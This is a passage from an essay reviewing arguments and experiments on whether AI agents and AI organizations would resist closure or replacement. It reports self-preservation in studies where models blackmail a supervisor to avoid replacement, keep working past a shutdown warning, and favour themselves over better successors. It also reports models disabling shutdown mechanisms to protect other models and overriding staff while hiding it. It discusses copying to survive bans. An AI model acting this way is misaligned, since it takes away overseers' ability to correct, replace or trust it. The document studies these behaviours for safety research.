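The charity director's staff rent is $200,000, so if forging a report of new cases would raise the charity's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, the forgery is worth $40,000 to her. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that a court convicts her, and she would count a conviction as a loss of $2 million, the forgery costs her $100,000 on average, so she won't do it even if she is entirely selfish. Similarly, a company might profit from the murder of a rival's chief executive, but most of the profit would go to shareholders, while the people who arranged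 the murder would risk prison.

Let K be what members would personally lose by defending the organization in a particular way, including their discomfort at doing something they think is wrong. If they give the mission and their own interests equal weight, their reason to defend it is (1 − r)M + S − K. An AI organization that cared only about the mission would have just (1 − r)M. Replacing people with AI agents of this kind therefore removes S − K, and the drive to survive becomes weaker if S is larger than K and stronger if K is larger. With M at 100 and S at 20, as before, the results might be:

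| Situation | Means of defense | People's reason to use it | AI organization's reason to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others would do half as well (r = 0.5) | Letter to donors (K = 2) | 68 | 50 |
| Others would do half as well (r = 0.5) | Forged report (K = 90) | −20 | 50 |
| A better successor is ready (r = 1.1) | Letter to donors (K = 2) | 8 | −10 |
| A better successor is ready (r = 1.1) | Forged report (K = 90) | −80 | −10 |

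The change has both effects here. When a better successor is ready, the people write to their donors, while the AI organization hands over the work. When no successor is ready, the people only write letters, while the AI organization writes letters and also forges the report. The figures leave out the harm to the mission if someone discovered the forgery, which would give either group a reason to avoid it.

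Legal scholars have discussed organizations with no human members. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) considers legal entities in which a computer program makes every decision and the person who launched it can no longer change it. Shawn Bayern had proposed a way to set one up, in which someone forms two limited liability companies, makes each the only member of the other, and then withdraws from both. One of Bayern's examples is a program that runs a vending machine business and pays people to install and stock the machines.

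LoPucki expects such an entity to care about its own survival, if at all, only as a means to some other goal. This could make the entity easier to close than a human organization. He cites the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's example of an AI that wants to maximize widget production and might do best to commission a widget factory and then destroy itself. A human factory manager would be unlikely to consider that plan.

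But LoPucki's main conclusion is that removing people makes an entity more dangerous. It could be more ruthless, because even a very unscrupulous person would refuse to do some things. It would also be harder to deter, because a government can threaten a human controller with prison, and friends and relatives can put pressure on her, while a program running the entity risks only the resources it spends. This may be slightly overstated, since a program that needs those resources for its goal has some reason to avoid losing them.

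The program could also copy itself easily. LoPucki imagines that ten jurisdictions are considering a ban on these entities and that each has a 90 per cent chance of passing it. If the program had a copy in each, one would survive on average. If the jurisdictions decide independently, there is still a 35 per cent chance that every copy is lost, compared with 90 per cent if there were only one copy. But copying also makes each copy less important, so one copy has little reason to defend itself if nine others can carry on the work.

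Bayern saw few systematic disadvantages in allowing entities run by a program with no human members, because a program can already do the same things with the help of one willing person. The disagreement is over whether that person would ever refuse. Bayern is right that removing her changes little if she will do anything the program suggests, but otherwise the program could do things without her that she would have refused to do.

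Boing Boing's *What happens if you give an AI control over a corporation?* (2018) objects that governments seldom punish the people in charge of companies that commit crimes, so the restraint LoPucki fears losing is already mostly gone. This is a fair point about the threat of prison, but it applies less to the many ordinary employees whose cooperation a serious crime would require, since they may refuse or tell a journalist.

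Governments depend on people's cooperation even more than companies do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. If AI systems took over these jobs, a state could survive without satisfying the people who used to do them.

But private interest isn't the only possible source of restraint. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that much of the safety we get from AI systems' motivations will depend on the systems rejecting certain kinds of action, whatever the long-term results. In the table, an agent that reliably refused to forge reports would behave as if K were very large, even though it had no career or freedom to lose. Whether developers can train refusals that hold up under pressure is a separate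 question. The comparison with people shows only that an AI organization lacks one kind of restraint.

### Grace's comparison with corporations

Katja Grace, who writes for the research project AI Impacts, questions the usual argument for catastrophic risk from AI by applying it to corporations. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) summarizes that argument in three claims: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, the outcomes they want will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and such systems could take control of the future. Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from most people's, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can gather more power than individuals. If the argument were sound as it stands, we should expect corporations to bring about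 a catastrophe, but they haven't destroyed humanity. Grace accepts that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but most people don't think those problems could end humanity.

She anticipates the reply that corporations are different because they are "made of humans so can be somewhat reined in", or because they aren't smart or coherent enough. She answers that the argument about AI should then mention these differences and show that they matter.

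If corporations are fairly safe because of their employees, their good record gives no reason to expect AI organizations without employees to be safe. But Grace also gives a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on employees. Taking over the universe would help her a little in finding good romance, for example, but it would be so expensive and difficult that it isn't worth considering. She thinks the same is true of almost every human goal. Taking over might be easier for an AI system, but it would have to be enormously easier to become the best way to, say, increase Amazon's market share. If expense and difficulty are what keep corporations in check, they will also keep AI systems in check for as long as taking over remains expensive and difficult.

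Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It employs only a small part of humanity, and adding people doesn't increase its abilities as much as AI systems may be able to increase theirs. They grant that extremely well-coordinated corporations could become dangerous, but say that a corporation's members share only some values and have great difficulty coordinating.

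This reply holds that corporations couldn't go as far as an AI system, and it leaves open whether they have as strong a motive to survive and grow. But members' private interests still matter to the reply, because they are part of what makes coordination difficult. In the earlier free-rider example, each employee's share of the campaign took $750 worth of effort and was worth only $50 to her. Suppose instead that forty AI agents all want the same thing, and that the charity's survival is worth $400,000 by their common measure. Each agent's share raises the chance of survival by half a percentage point, which is worth $2,000 to all of them, so they all take part.

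AI agents won't necessarily share a goal in this way. Agents from different developers may have different goals, and even copies of one model may have trouble coordinating secretly. Steinhardt recommends using a variety of models so that some can check others, though he notes an argument that competition among AI systems with different goals could make the whole group behave worse.

Speed is another difference. A corporation can't react faster than the people who make its decisions, so governments often have time to respond. A group of AI agents could make and carry out many decisions before any official had read about the first.

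*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* objects to Grace's choice of example because the strongest organizations are governments, and their record is much less reassuring. They have built nuclear arsenals and apparently come close to using them several times, and some have seized great power and caused disasters. But no government has ruled everybody, and none seems to last forever. The essay concludes that it isn't clear which side this record supports. It adds that governments would never let a company keep nuclear weapons. Corporations may therefore have a relatively good record partly because stronger organizations constrain them, and AI organizations would be safe for the same reason only if something stronger could control them.

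### Drexler's case against a survival drive by default

Drexler disputes that being an AI system implies having goals. In *The Resource Frame* (January 2026), a revised version of his essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he writes that developers select models for useful work, whereas animals evolved a basic drive to survive because only those that lived long enough could reproduce. Developers can delete a model and use what they learned in the next one, so a model's improvements can last even if the model doesn't. Drexler compares this to breeding domestic animals. Dairy cattle give far more milk than their wild ancestors did, but need people to look after them.

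He also says that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. Omohundro's chess robot is different because its goal is to play. If a system is rewarded in training only for choosing good moves in the games it is given, it loses nothing on a day without games.

Drexler concedes that models can pick up survival-oriented behavior from human text. He also says that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct if their conditions are met, including the condition that the system acts on final goals. He accepts that some AI systems behave in goal-directed ways, and that certain kinds of training or design could make a system protect itself. But he claims that these behaviors result from particular choices, which developers can change, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce them.

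Drexler uses organizations as a model of how to use AI safely. In a large organization, some people draw up plans, others choose between them or ask for changes, others carry them out with limited authority and money, and others check the results. He proposes giving AI systems these separate roles, with people making the main decisions. At the parasite charity, one system might write five plans for protecting the villages, a second might criticize them, and the human board would choose one. A third system would then schedule the field visits on a fixed budget, and a fourth would report whether infections had fallen. None of these systems would need a lasting goal of its own. Drexler says this would reduce the risks but not eliminate them.

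But many organizations that divide their work in this way have fought to survive and grow. Weber's bureaucracies had a strict division of tasks, and the charity's board already bases its decisions on plans that other people write. Drexler could reply that human planners distort their plans to protect their jobs, and AI planners have no jobs. That reply holds only to the extent that the staff-interest account is right. If the mission itself gives a reason to continue, an honest AI planner that is asked how best to protect the villages may include the laboratory's survival in all five plans. The board could still reject them, which is the main advantage of Drexler's design, but it would have to think of closing the laboratory without the planner's help or ask for a plan that includes closure.

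The best reply to Drexler is that difficult tasks may bring back the condition he says is missing. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares argues that a system able to complete long and difficult tasks will tend to behave as if it wanted something, whatever happens inside it. A system trying to eradicate a disease over ten years, for instance, has to notice when a plan is failing and find another way, and being shut down halfway would be one more obstacle. Soares agrees that language models don't seem to have preferences that stay coherent over time unless a prompt or surrounding software tries to give them some. But people who want ten-year projects done have a reason to build such software.

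Jenner and Treutlein apply a similar argument to designs in which people stay involved. If an AI system only suggests plans and people carry them out, Jenner and Treutlein treat the people and the system together as pursuing the goal. They accept that a system can drive a car without being dangerous. But to do something that humanity can't yet do, a system has to find approaches that nobody has tried, and they expect many of those approaches to include acquiring resources or manipulating people. Dividing the work among several systems wouldn't remove such steps from the plan, but it would give people more chances to notice them if they understood the plan well enough.

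This reply doesn't refute Drexler. A system can work out which plan would best keep the charity open without trying to carry it out, and several limited systems under human direction might together complete a ten-year project. Soares describes a tendency, and its strength depends on what developers build.

Drexler thinks his critics have the harder case to prove, because they must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only that some designs avoid this. That is true if the question is whether safe designs are possible. But if the question is whether AI systems will try to survive and grow, Drexler would have to show that developers will mostly choose the safer designs, since a few widely used systems that do try would be enough to cause trouble. That could be hard to show, because a company that has to wait for a board to approve each plan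 may lose customers to one that lets its AI agents act alone.

Selection could also produce survival-seeking systems after training. Drexler allows for something like this when he lists profit maximization by AI or corporate entities among the ways such behavior could arise. Bayern's vending machine program, for example, has to earn enough to pay for its computer. If people launched a thousand such programs with slightly different rules, the ones still running after ten years would mostly be those whose rules led them to save money and avoid closure, even if nobody had designed them to survive.

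## Experiments on AI agents and groups of AI agents

Researchers can run a closure scenario a thousand times with an AI model and change only one fact about the successor. They can't do this with a charity's staff, so experiments on AI can create some of the cases that are hard to find among organizations. Most of these experiments are on single agents.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

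In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study led by Aengus Lynch. In its best-known experiment, a model could infer from a fictional company's email that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Other developers' models did the same, and Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of up to 96 per cent for Claude Opus 4.

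A model might resist replacement only because its successor would drop its goal, so the researchers also tested goal conflict and the threat of replacement separately. When the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal but nobody intended to replace it, models still leaked confidential documents in some runs. In another version, the researchers gave the model no explicit goal, and the only threat was replacement. The emails said the successor had the same priorities and performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail.

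If the emails were true, r was above 1, and a model that cared only about the company's aims should have welcomed the upgrade. Pursuit of a goal therefore can't easily explain the whole result. But in their written reasoning, some models doubted the claim about the successor's priorities, as the charity's staff might doubt a claim about the ministry's nurses. Others hardly considered the successor, or wrote that self-preservation was critical. The researchers suspected that a wish to survive, bad reasoning and distrust of the setup all contributed.

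The instructions may have contributed too. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes Wyatt Walls on an informal test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on a single line of the instructions, apparently one about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Even if so, people who deploy AI agents may write similar lines without thinking about their effect.

According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, so the blackmail results no longer describe current Claude models. But a model can do well on this test and still misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than later models in very different situations. Anthropic also says its audits can't yet rule out that Claude would take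 catastrophic action on its own in some circumstances.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, used a much less dramatic threat. Thorstad describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues there asked thirteen models to solve a list of math problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

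These models had a task to finish and no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Explaining that the model should comply even if this interrupted its work lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else.

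A team at Google DeepMind replied that it was unclear to the models which instruction took priority. When the team told three models that shutdown took priority and explained how to carry it out, the resistance disappeared, even when the team added that it would wipe the model and install a more capable one. In about a third of the runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed to comply with the original instructions, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

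The DeepMind team also ran a test close to that of a completed mission, asking the models to shut down only after they had submitted all their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500. No model resisted once the task was done, as the mission-based account predicts. A strong drive to keep running would have given the models as much reason to resist after the last answer as before it. But obedience also explains the result, because the only instruction left after the last answer was to shut down.

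People disagree about how reassuring this is. If resistance comes only from the assigned task, a developer can remove it by limiting the task or saying which instruction has priority. But Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that systems would resist shutdown because it would interrupt their task. Their argument applies even to a model with no lasting wish to survive, since it could work out anew in each task that shutdown would get in the way. The disagreement is mainly about whether developers can reliably set such limits in plain language. Grok 4's results show that ordinary wording can fail, and the DeepMind team didn't claim that its own wording would work everywhere.

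Thorstad thinks Palisade's results provide little evidence about whether people could shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. The results came from a single study, the task involved no significant harm, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance to shutdown.

Later studies also suggest that agents' goals strongly affect whether they scheme. Fortune (2026) reports a Google DeepMind finding that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt emphasized the importance of their goal. The researchers also said that companies' real prompts almost never contain such language. In stress tests of five agents, *SchemeArena* (2026) found that adding a long-term goal increased scheming more than any other factor, although the agents schemed to some extent without one.

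### Judging a better successor

A shutdown script doesn't include a successor to take over the work. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether an AI system would accept replacement by a better one. The researchers generated 1,000 scenarios in which someone must decide whether to replace one AI system with another that scores up to 5 percentage points higher on standard tests. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. The scores were the same both times, so a model that based its answers only on performance should have given the same answer in both roles.

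The researchers measured how often a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old system, but recommended installing the new system when it played the new one. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 per cent of scenarios. The rate was 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning, 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model that chose at random would favor its own role in both answers in 25 per cent of scenarios and answer against it both times in another 25 per cent. Migliarini and colleagues found that the second pattern almost never occurred, so chance can't explain the high rates.

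The models gave excuses similar to those one might expect from the charity's staff. In the role of the system in use, a model would cite the cost and risk of switching, which the scenario hadn't mentioned, but in the role of the newcomer, the same model described these costs as negligible. The bias was strongest when the newcomer was less than 2 points better and weakened as the gap grew.

The models might have argued for whichever side they were given. To check this, Migliarini and colleagues also asked them to judge the scenarios as outsiders. When the gap was small, the models often preferred to keep the old system even as outsiders, which is reasonable if switching has drawbacks. Across all the scenarios, the answers models gave as the newcomer followed those they gave as outsiders. But in the most biased models, the answers given as the old system agreed with the outsider answers weakly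 or not at all, so most of the inconsistency came from models resisting replacement when they were the old system. They may still have been playing a role, since people in offices and in stories usually defend their jobs.

One Qwen model showed the bias in 76.6 per cent of scenarios, and a version trained to reason at length showed it in 33.2 per cent. When the researchers described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one, these rates fell to 67.9 and 16.7 per cent. The drop could reflect something like family loyalty, but it could also be that a system that cares about its goals has some reason to think a descendant will share them, which would raise r. An explicit instruction to accept replacement lowered the rates further, to 32.1 and 3.2 per cent.

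The researchers also gave models their real identities and published test scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials, but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost every rival in most trials, including some with lower scores. Its low rate of bias may therefore come from deference rather than good judgment. Similarly, a charity that let a less effective one take over its work in villages would show no drive to survive, but it wouldn't be serving its mission.

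### Models that protect other models

In 2026 researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses asked seven AI models to do tasks that would shut down another model. *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (Toback, 2026) describes one case, in which a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server. Fortune (2026), which describes the study as a working paper, reports that all seven models acted to preserve the other model. It also reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when it had a good history with the other model. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the prompts had not stressed the importance of completing a task.

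This is hard to explain by the assigned task, which required the shutdown, or by a wish to keep running, since the models' own survival was not at stake. The models may have learned loyalty from human writing, or their training against causing harm may have led them to treat deleting an AI as harm. Whatever the cause, agents that protect one another could keep an AI organization going even if none of them cared about its own deletion.

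Some newer models also override people on another model's behalf. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a model working at an AI laboratory objected to an experiment because of what it would do to another model, and the staff overruled it. All twelve models tested intervened without permission in some runs, but most told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produce such failures, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

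### Imitation, the task and a preference for continuing

It is doubtful that AI agents lack self-interest, since, as Drexler grants, they may learn survival-seeking behavior from human writing. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, human-like behavior is the default result of learning from such text, and the company says it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

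In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude that the blackmail came mostly from the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge collection of human writing, rather than from rewards in later stages that accidentally encouraged it. Later safety training had consisted mainly of conversations, and didn't prepare the model for jobs in which it uses tools and acts by itself. They think that in this unfamiliar situation Claude took the prompt for the beginning of a dramatic story, and behaved as an AI character in such a story would.

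In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the researchers gave it a name other than Claude. The new name changed neither the task nor what the model stood to lose, so these can't explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on invented stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced misbehavior, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on a larger set of stories and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

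This is good evidence that human writing contributes to the behavior. However, the effect of the stories is weaker evidence about motive than the effect of the name. Stories about honorable characters might teach a model not to blackmail people, whatever its goals are, just as a good upbringing might stop an ambitious employee from forging a report without making her less ambitious. A behavior that a model first learned by imitation could also become a stable preference.

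To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to change one circumstance at a time:

| What researchers change | If the model is imitating a character | If it is pursuing its task | If it prefers to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| It finishes the task before the shutdown | Resistance depends on how such stories usually go | It complies | It resists |
| An equally good successor takes over the task | The same | It complies | It resists |
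| It can keep running only by abandoning the task | The same | It refuses | It accepts |
| It has a different name, with the same task and stakes | Resistance may change | No change | No change |

The experiments so far don't all support the same explanation. The models that shut down after their last math answer behaved as if only the task mattered, or as if they were obedient. Those that blackmailed an executive, even though their successor had the same priorities, behaved in neither way. Claude's sensitivity to its name suggests imitation. Different models may have different motives, and one model may have several.

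Strong evidence that a model prefers to keep running would have to come from many unrelated situations. If a model gave up correct answers in a math test, points in a game and money in an office simulation, each time to keep running, and did so whatever name it was given and without a dramatic plot, neither imitation of its training text nor pursuit of its task would explain this well. The distinction matters most for prevention, because developers could reduce imitation by changing the training text and could set clearer limits on the task, but neither remedy is sure to remove a stable preference.

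### A group can behave differently from its members

The most relevant study of groups is *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, in which Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to AI organizations built from the same model. They used five models and 12 tasks, and in each task a business goal was in tension with good conduct.

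In each of ten tasks, a consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based the tasks on conduct that US federal agencies had punished, such as a lender's discrimination against borrowers. Managers oversaw the work, specialists analyzed matters such as costs, and interns did small jobs such as searching the web. They communicated by email, and a communication director wrote the final proposal.

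The other two tasks went to a software team, where a project manager divided the work among coders who approved one another's code. In one task, the team had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, although false articles attracted more views. In the other, it had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

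A language model graded the consultancies' proposals on two seven-point scales, one for business value and one for compliance with the published guidelines that Anthropic uses to train Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organizations scored higher than single agents on business value but 2.92 points lower on the guidelines. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues left out refusals. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing which kind of system wrote them also rated the organizations' as less ethical.

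Shen and colleagues identify two likely causes in the agents' messages. Dividing the work left many agents with narrow jobs, and an agent that was asked only for financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was harmful. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but the other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Among the coding agents, one approved another's plan to promote as much misinformation as possible, although its own program was more balanced.

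None of these agents had a career to protect, so an organization can behave quite differently from its members even without staff self-interest or the votes that produce the discursive dilemma. The finding also weakens the hope that scrupulous members will restrain an AI organization. One agent's refusal to forge a report of new cases won't prevent the forgery if the others stop messaging it and one of them writes the report.

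The shape of the organization made little difference. Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements with between 3 and 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some without. The model mattered much more. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in two of the three settings, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Organization's score minus single agent's score | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
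| Consultancy, guidelines | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Consultancy, business | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News articles, good conduct | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| News articles, business | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis, good conduct | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| Sepsis, business | +0.163 | +0.013 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but the two OpenAI models had no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on the guidelines both alone and in a group. GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so its organizations worked badly. Better training of single agents can therefore improve a group's behavior, but in the news task it left the gap as wide as before.

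The study showed that a group of agents can overlook something its members would have considered if working alone. A group could easily overlook the question of whether its organization should still exist. If one agent writes the charity's grant application, another forecasts its costs and a third plans next year's field visits, perhaps none of them will ask whether the parasite is extinct. This is a guess, because the study didn't measure survival or growth. Nobody offered to close the consultancy, and it couldn't ask for a larger budget.

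Groups of AI agents can also do serious harm without seeking to survive. During a test, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### An experiment on closure

A direct test would give an organization of AI agents the chance to close. Researchers could simulate a version of the parasite charity with AI agents as director, planner, laboratory manager, fundraiser and treasurer. The charity would operate normally for a simulated year, long enough to sign leases and make plans. Its board would then ask the agents to recommend whether it should continue. The instructions would have to leave both answers open, because if the agents were told to close the charity, closing it would show only that they follow instructions.

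In one version, several independent laboratories would report that the parasite is extinct. In another, a trial would show that the ministry monitors 30 per cent better than the charity, so r is 1.3. In a third, the ministry would monitor only half as well as the charity, so the charity should stay open. An organization that still recommended closure would be deferring too readily, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done when it accepted weaker rivals. The researchers could also offer the charity money to run a museum.

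The researchers would have to vary what happens to the agents separately from what happens to the charity. If the charity closed, they would delete the agents in half of the runs and move them to equally demanding work elsewhere in the other half, which corresponds to guaranteeing the employees new jobs. If the agents resisted closure only when they faced deletion, the likely cause would be a preference for their own continued operation, or an imitation of one. If they resisted in both cases after the parasite was extinct, they might be attached to the charity, or its plans and routines might be keeping it open.

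A single agent with access to all the charity's files and an outside agent with no role in the charity should also answer the same question. Suppose the outsider recommended closure in 95 per cent of runs, the single agent in 90 per cent and the organization in 50 per cent. Most of the resistance to closure would then come from working as a group. The researchers could read the agents' messages to find where the news of extinction stopped being passed on. If the laboratory manager proposed closure and the other agents then stopped writing to the manager, the researchers would have found the kind of mechanism that Elster demanded.

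To study growth, the researchers could offer to double the charity's budget when the extra villages were at almost no risk. They could also list closure as an option on the planning form in some runs and leave it out in others. If that alone changed the recommendation, the form would explain some of the behavior that the staff-interest account attributes to employees.

If resistance rose from 10 per cent in one version to 30 per cent in another, researchers would need about 60 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They should also run every version under several names and in plain language, in case the agents are following the plot of a familiar story.

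Some models would probably recognize that they were being tested. Migliarini and colleagues found that telling a reasoning model it was in an evaluation lowered its bias from 33.2 to 19.7 per cent, so an organization that closed willingly in a simulation might resist in real use. A simulated year is also much shorter than the decades over which people become attached to a charity. Researchers could give some organizations one year of history and others ten before making the offer, and see whether the older ones were harder to close.
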